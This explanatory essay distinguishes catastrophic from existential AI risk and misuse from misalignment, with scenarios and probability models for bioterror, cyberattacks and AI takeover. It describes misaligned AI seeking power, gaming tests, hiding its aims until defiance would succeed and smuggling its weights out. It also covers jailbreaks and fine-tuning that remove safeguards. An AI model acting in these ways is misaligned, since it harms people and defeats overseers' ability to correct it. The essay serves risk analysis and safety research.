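# Biological and Cyber Misuse as Catastrophic Risks, and How They Differ from Existential Risk from Misaligned AI

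## What catastrophic, existential, misuse and misalignment mean

AI could contribute to very large-scale harm in at least two ways. People could use AI systems to help make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which researchers call misuse. AI systems could also pursue aims that neither their developers nor their users intended, which researchers call misalignment. Governments, companies and academics have described both dangers as catastrophic, and some have called both existential.

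Arguments about these labels often confuse severity with cause. "Catastrophic" and "existential" describe how large and lasting a harm would be, while "misuse" and "misalignment" describe what would cause it. Calling bioterrorism a catastrophic risk and misaligned AI an existential one is therefore a substantive claim, not one that is true by definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), sorts risks by cause and by severity separately. An earlier web version, CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, states that either cause can lead to either degree of harm, which gives four combinations of cause and severity.

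| | Catastrophic (humanity can recover) | Existential (humanity cannot recover) |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Terrorists use an AI system to help make a pathogen, and the outbreak kills millions before it ends | Someone uses an AI system to help make a virus that kills everyone |
| **Misalignment** | AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and do a trillion dollars of damage before people shut them down | An AI system far more capable than people, given the wrong goal by mistake, wipes out humanity in pursuing it |

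Both examples in the right-hand column come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which lists a "badly programmed superintelligence" and a deliberately made "doomsday virus" among the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end. The trillion-dollar case is based on an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Rose Hadshar cites in a comparison of AI forecasts. The grid doesn't imply that the four cells are equally likely, and much of the disagreement is over how likely the top-right cell is.

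Besides misuse and misalignment, Grey and Segerie recognise a third cause, which they call systemic. This is harm that builds up from the way AI fits into economies and politics, without anyone misusing a system or any one system misbehaving. The terms "biological" and "cyber" describe means of attack, not causes. Hadshar records that when forecasters discussed how AI might drive humanity extinct, they suggested bioweapons as one of the mechanisms the AI systems themselves might use. An engineered pathogen can therefore fall under either misuse or misalignment.

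### Existential risk and the test of recovery

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers any risk whose bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable future development. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that "premature" is needed because physics will eventually end humanity, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

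Existential risk includes more than extinction risk, the risk that every human dies. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: humans go extinct, civilization collapses for good, or civilization stays intact but is stuck in a terrible form. Bostrom (2013) describes four classes, and humanity survives at least for a time in three of them.

An outcome can count as existential even if nobody dies. Misaligned AI systems might gain lasting power over humanity, an outcome known as AI takeover, and still keep eight billion people fed and housed. If those people and their descendants could never again change how they live or what their civilization does, humanity would lose most of what it might have become, and that loss is existential under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Grey and Segerie list permanent disempowerment by AI among existential risks. A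 human dictatorship could have the same effect. Greaves gives the example of an oppressive regime whose technology gives it permanent control of the whole world. She observes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to accept this case as an existential catastrophe.

Disempowerment is existential when it is permanent and the future that follows is drastically worse than the one it replaced, so not every case counts. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that Ord did not mean his focus on humanity to exclude the value of other animals or of humanity's successors. It also reports that Greaves allows that even humanity's replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers' lives are as rich as human ones.

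Existential catastrophes differ from other catastrophes mainly in being permanent. In 2002, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, or a world war fought with conventional weapons, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be existential if it were permanent, even if its first ten years were identical. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because nearly all of human history could still lie ahead of the first war's survivors. Bostrom adds that civilization would probably be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery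 would fail. Likewise, anyone who calls a pandemic existential needs to explain how the disease would reach the last survivors or what would keep them from rebuilding.

If the test counts only the actual outcome, nobody can apply it with confidence until much later. Greaves points out that somebody living just after a worldwide takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, because the regime might fall in fifty years. She prefers to ask how much of the future's *expected* value an event destroys. A takeover that looks almost certain to last would then qualify when it happens, even if the regime later falls.

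Some critics reject ranking existential risks above other catastrophes. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set an unnecessarily high threshold for existential risk and put events of mass suffering in a lesser category. Bostrom did say that "endurable" is not a synonym for acceptable, but in practice the labels still imply a ranking. How much more existential risks should matter is partly a moral question. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concede that the answer depends very sensitively on how much weight to give people who do not exist yet.

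### How large is "catastrophic"?

Bostrom and Cirkovic, who edited the standard early collection on the subject in 2008, used "global catastrophic risk" loosely to mean a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They treated existential risks as an especially severe subset. Writers on AI more often reserve "catastrophic" for harm that humanity could recover from, as Grey and Segerie do. Bostrom and Cirkovic considered a disaster with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage too small to count and one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage large enough, and they deliberately left the range in between vague. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, still found no "single crisp definition".

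Laws and surveys need a threshold for what counts as catastrophic, and each sets its own. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. It set the threshold at more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and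 colleagues, 2025), required the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is roughly 800 million people, or 16 million times California's threshold of 50.

Two hypothetical disasters show how much the choice of definition matters. One is a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and the other is a cyberattack that costs 150 billion dollars and kills a handful of people. AI contributes to both, and the world recovers from both.

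| Where the line falls | Pandemic, 20 million deaths | Cyberattack, 150 billion dollars, few deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of property damage | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, if the losses count as property damage |
| Saeri and colleagues: more than 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars clearly enough | Catastrophic | In the vague zone |
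| Karger and colleagues: more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic |
| Extinction: everyone | No | No |

The pandemic would be among the worst events in living memory and would still reach only a fortieth of the tournament's threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would meet it. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death may each have killed a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. The 1918 influenza, with 50 to 100 million deaths, would also fall short. Grey and Segerie still give that influenza as an example of a catastrophe, although they too mention a figure of about 10% of the world's population. Their figure covers people affected, not just people killed, so it is much easier to reach.

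The cyberattack is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether a definition counts financial losses. The tournament counted only deaths, so no financial loss could qualify, however large, and its low forecast of "catastrophe" is no reassurance about attacks on banks or payment systems. Definitions that do count money weigh it differently against deaths. Dividing each financial threshold by the matching death threshold gives about $100,000 per death for Saeri and colleagues, $1 million for Bostrom and Cirkovic, and $20 million per death or serious injury for SB 53. The financial threshold in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study is therefore easy to cross relative to its death threshold. They acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

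A scale based on deaths also doesn't cover all of existential risk. It ends at extinction, which the tournament defined for practical purposes as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A permanent takeover that killed nobody would not register on it. Such a takeover could fall under intangible harm in the Delphi study, but the tournament's two questions would not cover it. Hadshar notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the tournament's for this sort of reason.

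### How a model can help an attacker, or go wrong by itself

A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text. It can answer questions, write computer code and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks. An attacker who lacks knowledge can ask it for help. Researchers measure this help as uplift, meaning how much better someone does with the model than with other resources, such as a search engine. They make this comparison because the same information may already be on the internet. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this was a reasonable objection to worrying about early systems, but that it has weakened because models have become good at combining scattered knowledge into a form people can act on. A novice may gain explanations of what he does not understand, while an expert may mostly save time or get past a particular obstacle. In a cyberattack,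 the model can do part of the work by writing the program and sometimes running it. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory, where advice is of limited help.

Developers try to block this kind of help by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters over what users type and what the model produces. They can also check who a customer is and close an account. These safeguards are hard to get right, since a question about how a virus evades immunity might come from a vaccine researcher. Nielsen argues that useful truths tend to be very close to dangerous ones, and that companies, armies and open-source groups will not agree on where to draw the boundary.

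Most safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights has the model. Some developers publish them. These open-weight models are cheap to adapt and easy for outsiders to study, but a downloaded copy runs on the user's own machines, where the developer cannot filter its use, close the user's account or take the model back. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not survive determined tampering. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

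Misalignment does not require an attacker. It can arise from ordinary training, in which developers choose a measure of success rather than writing a model's aims directly, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs score better. This strengthens whatever tendencies raise the score, including ones nobody wanted. Sometimes the measure is flawed. If a coding model is rewarded whenever a program passes a set of tests, it can earn the reward by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call specification gaming. Sometimes the measure is sound, but two different aims would score equally well on the training examples. A model that learns to give true answers and one that learns to give answers its graders like will score the same as long as the graders catch every mistake, but will behave differently on questions the graders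 cannot check. This problem is called goal misgeneralization. An "aim" here is a steady tendency to steer towards some result, and implies neither malice nor feeling. In Bostrom's 2002 example, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and without any malice it turns the solar system into a calculator.

A model that cheats on its tests is misaligned in the same sense, but its developer can usually notice the cheating and retrain the model. Loss of control begins when people can no longer correct or stop the system.

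## How misuse and misalignment differ as causes of harm

By 2019, writers on AI policy usually divided its dangers into misuse and accidents, in which systems cause harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found this division useful but too narrow, because it draws attention to the last step before the harm. Their example of an earlier step is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called risks of this kind structural, a category close to Grey and Segerie's systemic risks. The technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so replacing any one decision-maker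 would barely change the danger.

Later classifications keep misuse and structural risks but often split accidents into separate groups. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates disasters caused by careless or overcomplicated organizations from "rogue AIs", systems that people fail to control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a single group, malfunctions, for unintended harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while mistakes and structural risks have no adversary.

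| | A person means harm | A system does unintended harm | No single person or system is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risks; rogue AIs | AI race |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |

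Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by asking whether the system knew what it was doing. An AI agent that burns out a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. A model is misaligned if it gives a wrong answer that is convincing enough to pass human checks, even though it has learned enough to know better. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to cover biases instilled by training. The scheme is meant to help developers choose what to work on. Ordinary safety testing already works well against mistakes, and a single developer can do little about structural risks, so the remaining problems are keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad users (misuse) and keeping the system's own behaviour within bounds (misalignment).

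### The two causes, point by point

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention drives the harm? | A person's | No person's; training produced an aim that nobody wanted |
| Does the model obey? | It obeys the user, usually against the developer's wishes | It departs from what both of them want |
| How many independent attempts? | Potentially many | Few, because there are few frontier models |
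| Does one flaw affect every instance? | Attackers have their own plans and make their own errors | Copies of a model share its flaws |
| Does the attacker adapt after the first blow? | People can, until someone stops them | The system can, possibly for as long as it runs |
| What warning is there? | Earlier attacks and failed attempts | Smaller failures in weaker systems, unless the system hides its aims |
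| Can people repair the damage? | Usually, if enough people and institutions survive | Less often, because the system may resist |

The second row needs qualification. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, makes the model more obedient to the user and less obedient to the developer. A developer who wanted to cause harm would not need a jailbreak. A misaligned model may follow instructions in every respect except the one that causes the harm.

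Independent attacks and a flaw shared by many copies of a model can cause the same average number of harmful events, but with very different chances of many happening at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people acting independently each have a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying out an attack this year. The average is one attack, and the chance of at least one is about 63%, but the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one model share a flaw that has a one-in-1,000 chance of making them all fail this year. The average is still one harmful event, but there is a 99.9% chance that no copy fails and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. Several years without harm would therefore be evidence that the risk of misuse is low, but almost no evidence about the risk from misalignment.

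In practice, misuse incidents can also cluster, because attackers learn from one another and a single jailbreak may work on every copy of a model.

Once a weapon has gone off or a machine has failed, the damage is usually passive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but nothing is working to spread it, whereas a capable AI system with conflicting aims would work against the people trying to contain it. A virus falls in between, since it evolves but cannot plan. Human attackers do plan, and a network intruder can change methods when defenders notice. But police can arrest them, and an epidemic can kill whoever started it. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might be unaffected by biological weapons, keep backup copies of itself, and have no "return address" for retaliation. He adds that humans would have advantages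 too, such as infrastructure designed for human use.

Carlsmith also expects a good number of warning shots before any very large misalignment failure, but they might not be enough. A system with long-term aims has an incentive to behave well until open defiance would succeed, so the most dangerous systems could give the least warning. People may also see a warning and carry on anyway. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

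A 2023 contest essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, gives estimates for the last row of the table. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.) Out of every 100 AGI-related catastrophes, it attributes 35 to loss of control and counts 22 of those as unrecoverable. The other 65 include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI made more likely or worse, and 23 of the 65 are unrecoverable. By these estimates, a loss-of-control catastrophe is much more likely to be unrecoverable (63% against 35%), but the two groups contribute about equally to existential risk because the others are more common. The figures are hand-assigned guesses without ranges. The essay also counts a worldwide dystopia as unrecoverable if the chance of recovery within 1,000 years is under 50%,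 which is a weaker condition than permanence.

### Calculating the risk of misuse

For each route to an attack, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this once with AI and once without, then add up the differences across all the routes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates the same difference after accounting for safeguards. A model that could greatly help attackers therefore adds little risk if few of them can get that help from it.

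The number of attempts is the number of people, times the share who are willing to attack, times the share of those willing people who are able to. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could use the model | 100 million | 100 million |
| Share willing to attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
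| Share of the willing who are able to make a serious attempt | 1% | 5% |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.005, or one in 200 years | 0.05, or one in 20 years |

In this example, AI makes five times as many willing people able to carry out an attack and doubles their chance of success, without making anyone more malicious. The expected number of successful attacks therefore rises tenfold, and the chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 5% to about 39%.

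In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, filled in a more detailed version with real estimates. The paper covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. In the main AI scenario, future systems can coach people in both laboratory work and planning, with no further safeguards. The number of people able to engineer a virus then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have less training in biology and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try.

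Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave slightly lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. That disagreement is much smaller than the uncertainty in Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario, which has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. The lower end of that range equals the central estimate without AI. Anterola and colleagues considered the public evidence on biology too thin to support any numerical threshold.

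They did attempt one for cyberattacks, where there is far more data, but they call even those inputs illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Most attacks have several stages, and every stage has to work. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If each stage has a 70% chance, it succeeds about 17% of the time. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than a great deal of help at one. The odds also improve when an attacker has more than one way to complete a stage, such as deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

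*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied this kind of model to nine cyberattack scenarios and found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven. The number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently favour low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the Google DeepMind report, adds that AI may help attackers evade surveillance and may disrupt defensive institutions, which need time to adapt.

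Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure figure that depends on how the model is released. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, since users can remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

### Calculating the risk of misalignment

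Carlsmith's argument starts from the premise that, whatever a system's goal, it will usually do better with more money, more computing power and less interference. A system that plans ahead and understands this has a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith divides the path from there to existential catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

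| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
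| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These 2021 figures give the often-quoted estimate of "about 5%." In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith is most torn about the third step, which gets only 40%. Developers cannot set a model's aims directly, which makes safety hard. But a system only needs to be safe in the situations it actually meets, and strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The main worry at the fourth step is that developers differ in caution. If these systems are hard to make safe and tempting to deploy, the less cautious developers will deploy them and others will feel pressure to follow. The fifth step is uncertain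 because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from a takeover, and the world might respond in time. On these numbers, about three in five trillion-dollar misalignment disasters stop short of takeover, so they are catastrophic but not existential.

Carlsmith lists several weaknesses in this method. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. When estimating a later step, they may also not fully assume that the earlier ones have happened. A takeover could also happen even if one of the six claims is false, so the product is a lower bound. The result ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own figures, and anyone who now considers the first step certain gets about 8% instead of 5%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of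 control too* avoids the single chain by dividing all AGI-related catastrophes into categories that must add up to 100%. It puts the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, though its inputs are no firmer than Carlsmith's.

A more basic dispute is whether misaligned systems would seek extreme power at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the objection that extreme power often serves an aim no better than moderate power does, and that pursuing it has drawbacks. They answer that this depends on whether the aim is limited, like "have fun tonight", or open-ended, like "maximize pleasure", and they expect commercial incentives to favour systems with open-ended aims. Another possibility they consider is that training produces a set of situation-specific habits with no overall goal. They reply that habits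 survive training because they work, and seizing power may be one that does. The paper acknowledges that these arguments are somewhat speculative and that systems with limited aims or situation-specific habits could be less dangerous. The danger therefore depends largely on what kind of aims training produces, which only experiments can settle.

Partial measures against misuse bring partial benefits. A safeguard that halves the number of people able to attack roughly halves the expected harm, so it is worth having even though some attackers get through. Misalignment is closer to all or nothing, because every later copy of a model inherits the result of its training, whether or not that training removed a dangerous tendency. But developers addressing misalignment can concentrate on a handful of models, while preventing misuse requires them to monitor millions of users. They lose much of that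 advantage if a model can detect when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, lists among its preconditions that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use.

### Objections to the distinction

Richard Ngo, in a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that drew on his research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As long as AI systems are tools, a person has to carry out the misuse. Once they are agents, a person can misuse one by telling it to do something harmful on its own, and from then on events look much as they would if the system had started without being told to.

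Ngo also argued that the technical work on misuse and misalignment overlaps. Tools that monitor users can also monitor models. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, resembles finding a model that will later change its behaviour on its own. A secret message that leads another AI system to misbehave is much like a jailbreak from an AI. Shah and colleagues' proposals support this argument, since they include monitoring and access restrictions as defences against both misuse and misalignment.

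Ngo thinks the identity of the actor matters more for governance than whether the harm is labelled misuse or misalignment. If terrorists are the main biological threat, open-weight models look dangerous. If the main threat is a state weapons programme, which will have advanced AI whatever anyone publishes, open-weight models might do more for the defenders. Both cases are misuse, but they point to opposite policies. Misalignment varies too, since a misaligned system on one remote server is a different problem from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems trying to take power illegitimately, and says outsiders mostly don't need to know which members are in charge.

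The proposal suits attempts to seize power better than it suits biological and cyber attacks, because a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible, or a criminal who wants a ransom, may not want to rule anyone. The right response also depends on who directs the conspiracy. Arresting the humans involved ends a conspiracy that humans direct, but if an AI system directs it, the system can recruit others.

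The AI researcher David Krueger made a different complaint in a 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger thinks that most of this risk is structural, as with climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Neither term fits a company that knew about a danger and went ahead, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and "misuse" suggests that someone caused it on purpose.

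Several readers replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. People still speak of the Three Mile Island accident, although the official commission on that nuclear failure assigned plenty of blame. Others said that the distinction was sound even if the word was not, because the people who switched the system on either wanted the outcome or didn't. They wanted to make this explicit because newcomers tend to assume that if AI killed everyone, somebody must have used it for that purpose. Krueger answered that intentions are often incomplete. One commenter had imagined two countries that each tell an AI system to win a war, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Both systems did roughly what their makers asked, but neither government wanted that result. The commenter eventually agreed that accident and misuse do not cover all the cases, but still regarded most takeover scenarios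 as clearly unintended.

Krueger objects to treating misuse and misalignment as the only categories, so this does not apply to the classifications that include a structural category. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that misuse and misalignment, where they occur, work differently.

### Mixed cases

One way to classify a case that involves both misuse and misalignment is to imagine removing each cause in turn and ask whether the harm would still have happened.

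| Case | Without anyone's harmful intention? | Without any unintended aims in the system? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system releases a pathogen or attacks power grids | Still happens | Prevented |
| Criminals steal a model and use it for attacks | Prevented | Still happens |
| A misaligned system recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights | Prevented, unless it finds another way | Prevented |
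| A would-be dictator builds an AI system to seize power, and it takes power for itself | The flaw remains, so a well-meaning owner could also lose control | Prevented, but the dictator wins |
| A company disables a safety feature to impress its managers, and someone dies | Still happens | Still happens |

When an AI system acting on its own uses a pathogen or attacks power grids, the cause is misalignment, whatever the weapon. Carlsmith lists hacking among the ways a misaligned system might gain power. Classifying risks by type of weapon can obscure this cause. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, scores risks on seven dimensions and marks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as intentional and human-caused. That description fits terrorism but leaves out AI systems that act alone. Vaccines and secure networks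 help against both misuse and misalignment, but account checks do not help when there is no malicious customer. The cause also affects how severe the harm could be, since a misaligned system that outlasts its first attack could go on to pursue the survivors.

Theft is ordinary misuse, except that a thief who holds the weights can retrain the model to serve new purposes, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out puts the thief in the same position as the model's designers. The smuggling example comes from Shah and colleagues, who recommend using the defences against both causes at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe another mixture, which begins as misuse when somebody deliberately releases an AI agent that nobody, including the person who released it, can control or call back.

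The example of the would-be dictator comes from the replies to Krueger. One commenter would count it as an accident, because what the dictator wanted makes no difference if he cannot get the system to do it.

The last row is based on a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would have made the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Nobody intended harm and the software was not pursuing an unintended goal, so the crash was neither misuse nor misalignment. The same pressures could lead a developer to release a misaligned model, in which case recklessness and misalignment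 would both be causes.

### When preventing one makes the other worse

The dictator's case also shows that successful alignment can be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more generally that an AGI may take power for itself if its aims differ from those of its makers, and that its operators may use it to take power if it reliably does what they want. Catastrophic misuse seems to require a fair degree of alignment, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that keeps departing from instructions.

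Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the dilemma is inescapable. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that an aligned AGI serves its operators by definition, whatever they want. They reply that it depends on whose goals the system serves. If it takes account of everyone whose interests matter morally, no one is left outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough to leave humanity in charge without perfectly serving any one person. But partial alignment could also do little to prevent a takeover and still make the system useful to attackers.

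Current methods of controlling how AI systems behave can also serve people who want to misuse them. When a model learns from feedback, people or other AI systems rate its answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But attackers also want a helpful and honest assistant, and a small amount of further training can remove the harmlessness. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering patterns in its internal activity, such as those associated with honesty or power-seeking. Anyone with access to the model's internals can use it to make the model less honest or more power-seeking. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, has a similar drawback, because people with bad aims can "correct" a system too.

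This argument is strongest for people who design a model, steal one or use an open-weight one, because they can all retrain it. It is weaker for ordinary customers, who can only type requests and try to get past refusals. The argument also relies partly on a comparison with a model that has had no alignment training, which would be of little use to anyone. It is harder to say how much misuse risk each further improvement in alignment adds, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative.

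Some approaches may largely avoid the tradeoff between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment. AI control treats the model as potentially untrustworthy, and monitors and restricts it to limit the damage it can do. This can work whether the harmful behavior comes from a person's instructions or the model's own aims. Governance that reduces competitive racing between developers, requires outside risk assessments and sets clear liability should also reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Decisions about open-weight release still involve a tradeoff, because publishing a model helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely but also gives attackers more freedom.

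The remaining approach is robustness, which means making a model behave consistently on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Success would block jailbreaks and keep the model's aims stable in new situations, without giving anyone finer control over what those aims are. But a model that nobody can redirect will also keep a badly chosen aim.

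## Whether biological or cyber attacks could end humanity

In August 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that AI-enabled bioterrorism had about a 10% chance of bringing down civilization and about a 30% chance of causing destruction on a world-changing scale. He gave both figures off the top of his head. Smith is fairly calm about most other risks from AI, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would end civilization. Many people who worry about AI instead rank misaligned systems as a far greater danger than terrorists.

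Nobody can directly test whether a biological or cyber attack could end humanity, so people on both sides argue from scenarios. One person sets out the steps that lead from today's world to the disaster, and others look for a step that fails. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both supporters and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. It therefore helps to ask how many people would survive each scenario and whether they could rebuild.

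### Why some writers call engineered pandemics existential

In Smith's scenario, set in 2029, an angry sixteen-year-old gets a model without working safeguards and asks it for a way to destroy the human race. The model designs a batch of viruses and finds a laboratory that will make them without asking questions. The viruses spread widely before anyone falls ill. Other AI systems design vaccines overnight, but most people are already infected, and antiviral drugs reach only about 5% of humanity in time. Another 5% are naturally resistant. The survivors are too few to keep civilization running, and within months humanity is back to Neolithic conditions. Smith stresses that the model is well aligned, in the sense that it does exactly what its user asks.

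The surviving tenth of humanity would be roughly as many people as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. The scenario is therefore a collapse, not an extinction, and it counts as existential under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions only if the survivors' descendants never recover. The story ends before showing whether they do. In an earlier Noahpinion post, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith went further and thought a similar attack could quite possibly kill the entire species. Swoboda and colleagues would use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, so the 2029 scenario would not qualify under their definition.

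Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that engineered pandemics "could constitute an existential threat to humanity". As part of their reasoning, they cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argued that AI assistants could increase this number, and the risk along with it, by orders of magnitude. But the risk they describe is of a pandemic that kills "millions, perhaps billions". More attackers would make such a pandemic more likely but would not make any single one more deadly, so a separate argument is needed to show that a pandemic could kill everyone.

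Hendrycks used more guarded language two years later in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe bioterrorism as a possible "worldwide calamity" that could surpass historical pandemics. They raise human extinction when discussing AI systems that improve themselves beyond anyone's control.

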